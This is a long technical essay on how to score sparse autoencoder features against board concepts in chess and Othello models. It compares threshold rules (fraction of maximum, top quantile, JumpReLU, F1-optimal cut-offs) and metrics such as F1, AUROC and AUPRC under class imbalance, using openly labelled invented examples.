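There is no theoretical reason to prefer one value of t. Karvonen and colleagues try values from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and keep the one with the best coverage, which is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Weak activations therefore usually seem to carry useful information about the board, at least when F1 is the score. Kutasov and Steinberg use 20% of the maximum, which they call an "arbitrary number". This is at the upper end of the range that worked best for coverage, but they use it to sort features by their place in the move notation, not to compute F1.

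The rule's weak point is the maximum, which depends on a single position. Suppose the highest activation of the invented feature is 10. At t = 0.2, the cut-off is 2 and F1 is 0.80. If the games used to record the maximum also include one unusual position with an activation of 20, the cut-off at t = 0.2 becomes 4. F1 then falls to 0.66 and precision rises from 0.86 to 0.96, although the scored positions are the same. An evaluator who looks for features with a precision of at least 0.95 would accept this feature only because of that one unusual position.

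Trying several values of t partly fixes the problem, since t = 0.1 now gives the old cut-off of 2. But this doesn't help if all features must share one t, because the maxima of the other features are unchanged. With an outlier of 100, the two lowest cut-offs on the grid would be 0 and 10, and the best achievable F1 would be 0.63.

The maximum also grows with the sample size, since adding positions can raise it but never lower it. How fast it grows depends on how the high activations are distributed. For illustration, if a feature's positive activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the expected maximum is about 7.5 among 1,000 firings and about 12.1 among 100,000. At t = 0.2, the cut-off rises from 1.5 to 2.4, and the share of firings above it falls from 22% to 9%. Kutasov and Steinberg recorded their maxima on 100 games, so their 20% cut-off is probably looser than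 it would be if they had used many more games.

The cut-off also depends on which tokens the evaluator uses to find the maximum activation. For example, a feature might reach 10 after the "x" of a capture but at most 1.5 at a full stop. If the evaluator takes the maximum over all characters, the 20% cut-off is 2 and the feature never fires at a full stop. If the evaluator takes it over full stops only, the cut-off is 0.3.

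A high percentile of the positive activations, such as the 99th, would be a more stable reference than the maximum. It is still unit-free, a single outlier barely changes it, and it converges as the sample grows.

### A fixed top quantile

Another rule fixes how often the feature fires. The evaluator picks a fraction a and counts the feature as firing on that fraction of positions, taking those with the highest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues define the same rule with a cut-off c, chosen so that a fraction a of all inputs has an activation of c or more. Bau, Zhou and colleagues used this well-known method on image models in *Network Dissection* (2017), giving each neuron the cut-off that it exceeded at 0.5% of all locations in a set of images.

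The rule doesn't depend on the feature's scale, and an outlier can't shift the cut-off by much. A larger sample makes the cut-off more precise without pushing it upwards. The rule also gives all features the same firing rate, which makes them easy to compare. But concepts have different base rates, which limits how high the scores can go.

Out of N positions, the feature fires on aN and the concept is true in bN. The number of correct firings cannot exceed either of these. Recall is correct firings divided by bN, so when a is smaller than b,

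recall ≤ a / b

Precision is correct firings divided by aN, so when a is larger than b,

precision ≤ b / a

In both cases F1 is at most 2 × (the smaller of a and b) / (a + b). The next table gives the ceilings for a = 0.5%.

| Base rate of the concept | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
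| 5% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.017 | 0.03 |

Even a feature that activates more strongly on every position with the concept than on any position without it can't score higher than these numbers. It would get an F1 of 0.03 for a concept that is true in 30% of positions, and that score would reflect only the evaluator's choice of a.

The ceilings apply to every other threshold rule too, because any cut-off gives some firing rate. A feature fires most often when the cut-off is zero, so its above-zero rate limits its recall at every threshold. In the SAEs that Cao and colleagues matched for sparsity, the average feature fires on 2.7% of positions. A disc of a given colour stands on a given square in about 27% of positions in a full Othello game, so an average feature could have a recall of at most 0.10 and an F1 of at most 0.18 for such a concept. The best coverage that Karvonen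 and colleagues report for Othello is 0.52. To reach an F1 of 0.52 for a concept with a base rate of 27%, a feature has to fire on at least 9.5% of positions. The best-matching features therefore probably fire much more often than average.

SAE features cause another problem for quantiles because most of their activations are exactly zero. If a feature is positive on only 0.2% of positions, no cut-off makes it fire on 0.5%. The position at the 0.5% mark has an activation of zero, and code that counts every activation "at or above the cut-off" will then treat the feature as firing everywhere. Code that uses "above the cut-off" will give a firing rate of 0.2%. (Neurons in image models rarely have this problem if their activations vary continuously.)

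An evaluator can remove the ceilings by choosing a cut-off that makes the feature's firing rate equal to the concept's base rate. Precision × firing rate always equals recall × base rate, so matching the two rates makes precision, recall and F1 equal. This method needs no search over cut-offs, but it needs a separate cut-off for every pair of feature and concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead tune the parameter a for each score. They choose the value that works best on a random 5% of the neurons and report results for the other 95%. They still had trouble finding one value that suits all neurons, and they think this partly explains why scores that use the full range of activations did somewhat better in their tests.

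### A threshold learned in training

Some SAEs have thresholds of their own. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature first computes a raw value zᵢ from the input, and its activation is

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Each feature has its own threshold θᵢ, which training adjusts along with the weights. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) trains such SAEs, along with JumpReLU transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes, on a model that plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board.

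Training adjusts θᵢ in small steps to improve an objective that includes a penalty on the number of active features. A tiny change in θᵢ usually switches no feature on or off, so the count can't be used directly to determine whether to raise or lower θᵢ. Zhang instead uses an existing approximation based only on inputs whose raw value lies in a very narrow band around θᵢ. The more inputs fall in this band, the more strongly the penalty pushes θᵢ up, because a small increase would switch the feature off on more inputs. The objective also rewards accurate move predictions, which counteracts the penalty when the activations that would be lost are useful.

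JumpReLU is attractive to an evaluator because each feature comes with a threshold, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one. Zhang also tried TopK SAEs, which keep exactly the k largest activations on each input. In early experiments this made the features much harder to interpret. The SAE still had to activate k features on simple positions at the start of a game and easy moves at the end, however little information there was to represent, and the extra activations were noise. With JumpReLU, the number of active features can vary between positions.

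But the training objective contains no board concepts, so θᵢ need not be a good cut-off for any of them. If faint signs of check make little difference to the next move, training may set θᵢ too high to detect them, and the feature's recall for check will be lower than its raw values would allow. A stronger sparsity penalty would raise θᵢ further. In Zhang's transcoders, about 25 of 8,192 features are active at a time, an average firing rate of 0.3%, so recall ceilings are low for common concepts.

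A learned threshold can also make several low values of t equivalent under the fraction-of-maximum rule. If a feature has θᵢ = 2 and a maximum of 10, it has no activations between 0 and 2, so t = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 all give the same detector. If scores stay flat at the low end of a sweep over t, the cause may therefore be the architecture rather than the concept.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained gated SAEs, which use one set of parameters to determine whether a feature is active and another to determine how strongly. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active depends partly on the other features, since a raw value of 3 may be among the k largest at one position but not at another. These differences make above-zero firing rates and scores hard to compare across architectures, even when the evaluator applies the same rule to all of them.

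### What happens when the cut-off goes up

Raising the cut-off can only remove firings, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision rises if the removed firings were correct less often than the firings as a whole. In the invented example, raising the cut-off from 0 to 2 removes 65 firings, and the share of these that were correct is 0.08, compared with 0.53 for all firings at the original cut-off. Precision usually rises in this way because stronger activations tend to be better evidence for whatever the feature represents.

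A high cut-off fails when a feature's strongest activations occur mostly in positions that don't fit the rule being tested. For example, an invented feature might have 90 activations between 1 and 5, with 81 of them in check, and 10 activations above 5, with only 2 in check. Perhaps it mainly represents an enemy knight close to the king and is strongest when the knight attacks two other pieces. Its precision for check is 0.83 at a cut-off of 0 and 0.20 at a cut-off of 5. A researcher who looked only at the ten strongest activations would have no reason to think of check.

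Precision also becomes erratic at high cut-offs because few firings remain. With three firings, it can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Cao and colleagues guard against this in their board reconstruction score by requiring that a precision of at least 0.95 be computed from at least 10 positions. With 10 to 19 firings, all of them must still be correct to reach 0.95, because 18 out of 19 is only 0.947.

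### The cut-off with the best F1

An evaluator can also tune the cut-off separately for each feature and concept, and usually does so to maximise F1. The best cut-off follows from a short calculation. Suppose the feature currently fires on S positions, the concept is true in B positions, and the score is F1 = 2 × correct firings / (S + B). Lowering the cut-off adds n more firings, of which a share q is correct. The new score is

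new F1 = (F1 × (S + B) + 2q × n) / (S + B + n)

The new F1 is a weighted average of the old F1 and 2q, so adding the new firings raises F1 exactly when q is greater than half the old F1. At the best cut-off, the weakest activations that still count have a q of about half the best F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy give this rule in *Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure* (2014).

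The invented feature's best F1 is 0.80. Half of that is 0.40, so a group of activations should count as a yes if more than 40% of its positions are in check. The share is 71% in the middle group and 8% in the weakest, so the cut-off is 2.

Since F1 can't exceed 1, including a group with a share above 0.5 always raises it. The minimum share is far lower for a poor detector. If the best F1 is 0.20, the feature should fire on positions where the chance of check is barely above 10%. A feature unrelated to the concept gets its highest F1 by firing everywhere, so tuning for F1 pushes useless features towards the always-on baseline.

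The rule applies to probabilities, so it works directly on a calibrated score, where 30% of the positions with a score of 0.3 have the concept. An activation of 3.2 isn't a probability, so the evaluator first has to estimate from labelled games how often the concept is true at each activation level. If this share doesn't rise steadily with activation, as with the knight feature above, a single threshold may not separate the positions worth including from the rest. When Yang and colleagues test explanations of language-model features, they take ten examples from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution instead of looking only at the top. Sampling chess positions the same way and counting how many in each tenth have the concept would show where the share drops.

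The base rate affects the best cut-off because it changes q. In the next table, only the proportion of positions with check varies. The invented feature's two activation distributions, one for positions with check and one for positions without, stay fixed.

| F1 when the feature counts as firing | Check in about 0.5% of positions | Check in 5% | Check in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | **0.59** | 0.66 | 0.67 |
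| Above 2 | 0.51 | **0.80** | 0.85 |
| Above 0 | 0.18 | 0.63 | **0.87** |

When check is rare, most weak activations are false alarms, so the strictest cut-off is best. But when half of the positions are checks, even the weakest activations are more often right than wrong. An evaluator who tunes the cut-off on a balanced sample would therefore choose 0. In games where check has a base rate of 5%, that cut-off gives an F1 of 0.63, while the strictest one gives 0.80.

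The peak can also be quite flat. Cao and colleagues tuned the cut-off of their illegal-move detector to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of illegal moves caught and the share of legal moves left alone. The best cut-off was 0.618, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.670, but a cut-off of 0.869 still gave 0.664. They describe their choice as a trade-off more than a sharp optimum. Moving the cut-off along such a flat peak hardly changes the score, but it can change the balance between misses and false alarms a good deal.

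### One threshold for all concepts or one for each

Coverage averages the best F1 per concept, and there are two ways to combine this with a search over t. If each concept may have its own threshold,

coverage = mean over concepts of [ the highest value over t of the best F1 at t ]

and if all concepts have to share one,

coverage = the highest value over t of [ the mean over concepts of the best F1 at t ]

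In an invented example, two concepts have best F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.40 at t = 0, and 0.60 and 0.80 at t = 0.2. With a shared threshold, coverage is the higher of the two averages, 0.65 and 0.70, so it is 0.70. With separate thresholds, it is the average of 0.90 and 0.80, which is 0.85.

Choosing the best threshold for each concept separately can never give a lower score than using one shared threshold t on the same data, because the evaluator can keep t for any concept where no other value gives a higher F1. The two scores are equal only when a single t is best for every concept.

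The published definitions differ on whether each concept gets its own threshold. Karvonen and colleagues' formula for coverage puts the search over the threshold t inside the average, so each concept gets its own. But their text describes trying each t and taking "the best coverage score", which means one threshold for all concepts. Yang and colleagues repeat the formula and state that they select both the feature and the threshold for each concept. Cao and colleagues' formula puts the search outside the average, so all concepts share a threshold.

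In the formula with separate thresholds, the evaluator looks for the best combination of feature and t for each concept. The same feature can therefore have a cut-off of 10% of its maximum for check and 60% for another concept, which effectively makes it two different detectors. A shared t allows less tuning, but it relies on the maxima to put all features on a common scale, and one outlier can distort a feature's maximum.

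Comparisons within one paper are safe if the evaluator treats all models alike. Yang and colleagues report a coverage of 0.428 for MoE-X, 0.424 for a standard model of the same type and 0.356 for an ordinary transformer. Comparing these with another paper's scores is riskier, since choosing t differently could easily change coverage by more than the 0.004 gap between the first two models. Cao and colleagues list 192 Othello concepts but mask the 64 for blank squares. The masked concepts add nothing to the total but still count in the average, so coverage can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667.

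For board reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues' formula uses the best t for each test position. This would not work for reading an unknown position from the features, because finding the best t requires already knowing the position. Yang and colleagues' version does not search over t at this step.

### Choosing the threshold on other games

A measured F1 includes random error, so the highest of several measured scores tends to overestimate the true F1. Suppose ten cut-offs all have a true F1 of 0.70 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors were independent, the highest measured score would average 0.78. Neighbouring cut-offs share most of their firings, so their errors are correlated and the overestimate is smaller, but it would still disappear on new games.

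The remedy is to choose t on one set of games and compute the score on another. It matters most for rare concepts, where a few positions can move F1 a lot, and for separate thresholds. A shared t is a single choice based on an average over hundreds of concepts, in which much of the luck cancels out. With 768 separate thresholds, each concept keeps its own lucky error. (Choosing the best of thousands of features has the same effect on a larger scale.)

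For board reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues find the high-precision features on one set of 1,000 games and score them on another, but they describe no such split for coverage. Cao and colleagues compute coverage on 1,000 held-out games, and their formula picks the t that maximizes the same score it reports. Holding out games from SAE training doesn't remove the resulting bias, though the bias should be small with a shared threshold.

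The split has to be by game rather than by position, since consecutive positions are nearly identical. The evaluator should also check that no game is in both sets. Cao and colleagues do this by comparing games move by move. To build a baseline of legal games for their detector, they started with 2,000 games and removed 778 that were also among the games to be scored. A feature's recorded maximum is less sensitive, because it uses no labels and cannot be fitted to a concept, but the evaluator should still fix it before scoring.

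The games used to set a cut-off should also resemble the games being scored. Cao and colleagues' illegal-move detector wrongly flags 31.7% of legal moves in the pool used to set its cut-off. With the same cut-off, it wrongly flags 37% of legal moves in a set of 500 games from that pool, with equal numbers of test moves from each stage between moves 10 and 34.

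## Choosing a score that still works for rare concepts

After setting a threshold, an evaluator must combine four counts into one number. For a rare concept, the result depends heavily on which score the evaluator chooses. In an invented sample of 10,000 positions, a concept is true in 100. A feature fires with the same activation on all 100 and on 100 others, so half of its firings are wrong.

| Score | What it measures | This feature | A feature that never fires |
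|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Chance that a random position with the concept has a higher activation than a random one without it, ties counting half | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | Share of positions on which feature and label agree | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation between firing (0 or 1) and label (0 or 1) | 0.70 | undefined |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.67 | 0 |
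| Precision | Share of firings that are correct | 0.50 | undefined |
| Intersection over union | Positions where the feature fires and the concept is true, divided by positions where at least one of these holds | 0.50 | 0 |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Accuracy is high because of the 9,800 positions where the feature doesn't fire and the concept is false. The feature makes 100 mistakes, all of them false alarms. A feature that never fires has the same accuracy, because it also makes 100 mistakes, though all of them are misses. *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* gives the standard warning that if 99% of the examples belong to one class, always guessing that class is 99% accurate.

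AUROC compares pairs of positions, one with the concept and one without. There are 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs here. The position with the concept has the higher activation in 980,000 of them and ties with a false alarm in the other 10,000, so AUROC is 985,000/990,000. For any feature that is simply on or off,

AUROC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

The 100 false alarms enter this formula as a share of 9,900 positions, so they hardly count.

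Like F1, intersection over union leaves out the silent, concept-free positions. Each of the two scores can be calculated from the other, since intersection over union = F1 / (2 − F1), and they always rank features in the same order. The correlation does use those positions:

correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. When TN is far larger than the other counts, it nearly cancels out of the formula, leaving approximately √(precision × recall). Here that is √(0.5 × 1), or 0.71, close to the exact score of 0.70.

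In the next table, the feature still fires on every position with the concept and on an equal number without it, and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Accuracy | AUROC | Correlation | F1 | Intersection over union and AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

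Half of the firings are wrong in every row, but accuracy and AUROC approach 1 as the concept gets rarer.

### Two sanity tests for scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a systematic test of 18 scores. They start with a neuron and the concept that describes it best, then damage the labels in one of two ways. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which makes the concept too specific. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, which makes the concept too general. A usable score should fall in both tests. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

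They ran the tests on real neurons in eight settings, with both image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. Five scores passed everything: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and intersection over union. (Cosine similarity is like correlation, but without first subtracting the averages.)

They treat the activation as the ground truth, so some of their names differ from the ones used here. The next table lists both. Its middle columns give the results for real neurons, and its last column comes from a separate comparison, explained below.

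| Score, with the label as the truth | Name in the paper | Score fell with half the labels removed | Score fell with the labels doubled | Known-concept comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Intersection over union | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.690 |
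| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| Precision | Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Recall | Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| *With the activation as the truth:* | | | | |
| AUPRC | AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| AUROC | AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |

The invented feature at the start of this section is a missing-labels case because it fires on twice as many positions as contain the concept. For real neurons in such cases, AUROC fell noticeably only about half the time. The reverse version, which the paper calls AUC, has the opposite weakness and fell for only 59% of neurons when the labels were doubled.

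Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to imbalance, which they illustrate with simulated neurons. Removing half of the labels from a neuron active on 10% of inputs lowered AUROC by 0.026. The drop was 0.0025 for a neuron active on 1% of inputs, and only 0.0003 for one active on 0.1%, too small to count. F1 fell by about 0.33 in all three cases.

AUROC therefore still ranks the perfect match first in these simulations, but the lead shrinks to a few ten-thousandths. Real neurons' activations match no concept exactly, so a lead that small can easily disappear.

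AUPRC has two versions, and the one that passed treats the activation as the truth. An evaluator who varies the threshold of a chess feature is computing the other, which treats the concept label as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version borderline because it passed on real neurons but failed on simulated ones in a single case, a neuron active on 49.9% of inputs. Doubling the labels there makes the concept true of nearly every input, so AUPRC is close to 1 for any feature. Piece-on-square concepts are never common enough for this to happen, but "has a queen" might be.

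### Neurons with a known concept

The last column of the table comes from neurons whose function is known in advance, mostly in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and checked how well each score ranked the correct pairings above the rest. They measured this with AUPRC too, since almost all pairings are wrong. A perfect score would get 1 and random guessing about 0.

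Correlation scored highest at 0.877, followed by the version of AUPRC that treats the activation as the ground truth at 0.841 and F1 at 0.814. The two versions of AUROC scored 0.757 and 0.765. The version of AUPRC that a chess evaluator would compute scored 0.690, below both versions of AUROC.

This comparison is also stricter than what a chess study usually needs. It ranks neuron-concept pairs from all neurons together, so scores must be comparable across neurons and concepts. Finding the best feature for check only requires comparing features on that one concept.

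### Top-and-random sampling

To score an explanation of a language-model feature, researchers often have another language model predict the feature's activations from the explanation. This takes a lot of compute, so they use a small sample, half from the feature's strongest activations and half chosen at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. With this sampling, doubling the labels lowered correlation, the best score overall, for only 60% of neurons instead of 99.9%. Correlation's result in the known-concept comparison also dropped from 0.877 to 0.661.

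This happens because the small random half usually includes no missed cases. If a feature fires on 1% of inputs and a concept is true of those inputs and another 1%, a sample of 25 random inputs has a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of containing at least one missed case. In the other 78% of samples, the overly general concept gets the same score as the correct one. The simulation gave a similar result, with correlation falling in 22.6% of trials at this firing rate.

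Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why some language-model explanations with very high correlations had low F1 scores. They note that an evaluator can still oversample strong activations if the calculation corrects for it. There is little reason to oversample with a board game, because a program can label every position.

### Where a passing score can still fail

Oikarinen and colleagues treat their tests as a minimum requirement. A score that fails shouldn't be used alone, but one that passes can still be bad. Their example is cosine similarity, whose result in the known-concept comparison fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when they added 1 to every activation of one set of neurons. The other scores did not change. An SAE feature that is zero on most positions has no such offset, but a neuron might.

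Correlation is sensitive to extreme activations, a weakness that matters more for SAE features. Suppose a feature perfectly detects a concept with a base rate of 1%, firing on 100 of 10,000 positions. Its activation is 1 on 99 of them and 50 on the last. F1, AUROC and AUPRC are all 1, but the correlation between activation and label is only 0.29, because the one extreme value accounts for most of the variance. If the evaluator first converts activations to yes or no, the correlation rises to 1. Computing it both ways takes almost no extra work, and a large gap between the two is a sign of outliers.

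The damage in the tests is also random, whereas real mismatches follow some pattern. For example, a feature might fire only on knight checks. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with real subclasses and superclasses of image categories instead of random subsets and supersets. Most scores behaved much as before, and AUROC fell for 54% of neurons when the concept was too specific. They are more cautious about the known-concept comparison, because final-layer neurons may differ from hidden ones. None of their settings involved a board game or an SAE trained on one.

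### The case for AUROC

AUROC needs no threshold, so it avoids the problems with outliers and tuned cut-offs, and multiplying all activations by a positive constant doesn't change it. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, as long as the kinds of positions within each of the two groups stay the same. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* stresses this last property and adds that a random detector has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate. Chance level is therefore the same for every concept on the list, which isn't true of F1 or AUPRC.

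McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and reject the common advice to prefer AUPRC when one class is rare. They used a language model to help review more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often repeat this advice without a citation, or cite papers that don't argue for it. Their main result writes both scores in terms of the false-positive rate:

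AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of (false-positive rate / firing rate)

Here b is the base rate, and each average is over the positions with the concept, using each position's own activation as the threshold. The invented feature has a false-positive rate of 100/9,900, or about 0.01, so its AUROC is 0.99, or 0.995 if ties count as half. AUPRC divides the same false-positive rate by the firing rate of 0.02, which makes it about 50 times larger and gives a score of 0.50.

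The two scores weight false alarms differently. Suppose a position that lacks the concept ranks just above one that has it. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it usually raises AUPRC more near the top. In a sample with 100 positive positions, making this swap at ranks 1 and 2 adds 0.005 to AUPRC. Making it at ranks 199 and 200 adds 0.000025 if the last positive position was at rank 200.

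This tendency holds in general but has exceptions, although McDermott and colleagues state it as a theorem without any. For example, if only the 11th and 13th positions in a ranking have the concept, moving the second up one place adds more (2/12 − 2/13) than moving the first up one place (1/10 − 1/11).

They conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose. AUROC suits comparing models for no particular use, while AUPRC suits a use in which false positives are especially harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern. Naming a feature seems closer to the second case. A researcher calls something a check feature because of what is on the board when it fires strongly, so false alarms among the strongest activations weaken the case for that name. AUPRC is therefore a reasonable choice here by their criterion, but not because check is rare.

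In practice, relying on AUROC to choose between features can also favor one that few people would pick to represent the concept. In the invented sample, a single miss lowers AUROC by 1/200 and a single false alarm by 1/19,800, so one miss lowers it as much as 99 false alarms. Suppose feature A fires on all 100 positions with the concept and on 500 others, while feature B fires on 90 of the 100 and nowhere else. A has the higher AUROC, 0.975 against 0.95. But five out of six of A's firings are false alarms, and its F1 is 0.29, against 0.95 for B.

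### AUROC in Othello and chess studies

An early experiment with SAEs on Othello used AUROC to count matches. The researcher trained a new Othello model and an SAE with 1,024 features, then looked for features with an AUROC above 0.9 for any state (mine, theirs or blank) of any square. Linear probes reached this threshold for 180 of the 192 square states, while the SAE had only nine such features, all for blank squares. After readers suggested training on earlier layers and using separate weights for the SAE's encoder and decoder, the count rose to 33.

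The original criterion was AUROC alone, with a cut-off of 0.9 that the researcher called "semi-arbitrary". A later summary describes it as high precision together with high recall, but a feature can reach that AUROC with low precision if the concept is rare. For example, a yes/no feature with a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 has an AUROC of exactly 0.9. Its precision is 0.82 at a base rate of 47% (roughly that of a blank square), 0.65 at 27% (roughly that of a disc of a given colour) and 0.05 at 1%.

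The criterion can also exclude good features. A feature that is right every time it fires and has a recall of 0.7 has an AUROC of 0.85, so it doesn't count, although its F1 is 0.82. With a base rate of 27%, the feature with a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 would have an F1 of only 0.79. An F1 criterion could therefore have given higher or lower counts than 9 and 33. The distortion is limited because Othello squares are fairly balanced, but the same cut-off would be far too lenient for many of the 768 piece-on-square concepts in chess.

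The Othello experiment also ran into the missing-labels problem. Several features had a decent AUROC for "this move is legal", but their activations showed that they detected blank squares. A move is legal only on a blank square, so these features fired on the right squares and on many others. If a square is blank in half of positions and a legal move in half of those, a perfect blank-square detector has an AUROC of 0.83 for legality, but a precision of 0.50.

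In their study of Maia-2, Jiao and colleagues used AUROC both to choose an SAE and to rank its features. They trained SAEs of various sizes and sparsity levels and tracked the best AUROC that any feature reached for each of 93 chess concepts (64 for piece locations and 29 others, such as checks and open files). They kept the SAE with the highest combined score, which had 16,384 features. Then, for each concept in a separate list of 172, they ranked the features by AUROC and kept the top 100.

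AUROC was a reasonable first choice. Reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether an SAE has learned anything about chess, and AUROC makes it possible to compare SAEs without setting thousands of thresholds. But an SAE with broad features for rare concepts could score higher than one with precise features, because false alarms lower AUROC so little.

This matters less for the second choice because they used the selected features to steer the model, amplifying up to 20 of them in positions that contain the target concept. What a feature does in other positions therefore had no direct effect on the result. With the model set to imitate the weakest players, steering raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features. The AUROC ranking clearly found something relevant to the concepts, but this doesn't show that the top feature for a concept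 fires only when the concept is present.

### The floor of AUPRC, and its ties

A feature that ranks positions at random has, on average, an AUPRC equal to the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore barely above chance for a concept with a base rate of 25%, but thirty times chance for one with a base rate of 1%. Without the base rates, AUPRC values for different concepts can't be compared. F1 and intersection over union have the same problem because the always-on baseline scores higher on both as the base rate rises. Its intersection over union equals the base rate.

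Rescaling the score as (AUPRC − b) / (1 − b), where b is the concept's base rate, partly fixes this by putting chance at 0 and perfection at 1. The two scores of 0.30 become 0.07 and 0.29. The rescaling aligns only the end points, and a feature with a fixed recall and false-positive rate will still score lower when its concept is rarer.

Balancing the sample raises the AUPRC floor to 0.5 and inflates AUPRC just as it inflates precision. For the invented feature, AUPRC would rise from 0.50 to about 0.99.

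AUPRC is very sensitive to the order of the strongest activations. Suppose the invented feature's 200 firings now differ in strength. If the 100 correct firings are the strongest, AUROC and AUPRC are both 1. If the 100 false alarms are the strongest, AUROC falls only to 0.99, while AUPRC falls to 0.31. F1 at a threshold of zero is 0.67 in both cases.

SAE features tie at zero on most positions, so the precision-recall curve has no points between the feature's weakest firing and the point where every position counts as a yes. Suppose a concept has a base rate of 1%, and a feature fires in a tenth of the positions with the concept and nowhere else. Treating the gap as a step, with the low precision at its far end, gives an AUPRC of 0.11. Joining the two points with a straight line gives 0.55. The step is safer, because no threshold can separate the positions where the feature is zero from one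 another. Oikarinen and colleagues use a step formula, and anyone comparing AUPRC values from two studies should check that both do.

### Averaging over concepts or pooling them

An evaluator with hundreds of concepts usually wants one overall number, which can come from averaging or pooling. Averaging computes a score for each concept and takes the mean. Coverage works this way, as does macro F1 in the classification literature, which averages F1 over classes. Pooling adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all concepts and computes a single F1 from the totals.

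In an invented example, one concept is true in 5,000 of 10,000 positions. Its feature fires correctly in 4,500 of them and falsely in 500 others, for an F1 of 0.90. A second concept is true in 100 positions. Its feature fires correctly in 20 of them and falsely in 20 others, for an F1 of 0.29.

| Invented example | Average F1 | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| After replacing the second feature with a perfect one | 0.95 | 0.90 |

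Replacing a poor detector for the rare concept with a perfect one raises the average by 0.36 but the pooled score by only 0.01. A pooled score can therefore be very high even when nearly every rare concept lacks a good feature.

AUPRC has a similar bias when pooled. McDermott and colleagues prove that if one group of cases has a much lower base rate than another, and the scores for the rarer group are well calibrated, the single correction that raises the pooled AUPRC most will almost certainly lie within the more common group. They also ran a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, in which each step tried 15 random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the best. Selecting for AUROC improved both groups, while selecting for AUPRC improved the common group and lowered the rare group's AUROC. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the two groups had similar base rates, and fitted the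 theory better where the rates differed more. Their groups were groups of people, but the same reasoning would apply to common and rare squares in a pooled table.

Averaging has the opposite drawback, because it gives a concept that is true in five positions the same weight as one that is true in 5,000. The rarer concept's F1 can jump by 0.1 or more when a single position changes. Groups with more concepts on the list also get more weight. In the combined score that Jiao and colleagues use to choose an SAE, the 64 piece-location concepts would make up 69% of a simple average, and checks and open files would share the remaining 31% with 27 other concepts.

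Some concepts on a list may never be true. The full list of 768 piece-on-square concepts in chess includes 32 that place a pawn on the first or last row, where no pawn can stand. F1 has no meaning for a concept without positive cases. If an evaluator's code records it as zero, the average over all 768 can't exceed 0.958, even for a perfect set of features. Requiring a minimum number of positive positions per concept avoids this and removes the noisiest scores, but the evaluator then has to report how many concepts are left.

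## Deciding which feature matches which concept

Once an evaluator has chosen the sample, the threshold and the metric, each pair of feature and concept has a score. The evaluator still needs a rule to decide which pairs count as matches. Board-game studies use four kinds of rule, each suited to a different way a model might store concepts.

| Matching rule | Procedure | Suits a dictionary in which |
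|---|---|---|
| High precision and high recall | Accept a feature if both exceed a cut-off such as 0.9 | each concept has one accurate feature of its own |
| Best F1 (coverage) | For each concept, keep the feature with the highest F1, then average over concepts | each concept has one main feature, which may be imperfect |
| Pooled precise features (board reconstruction) | Keep every feature with a precision of at least 0.95, and predict the concept whenever one of them fires | several narrow features share a concept, or one feature stands for several concepts at once |
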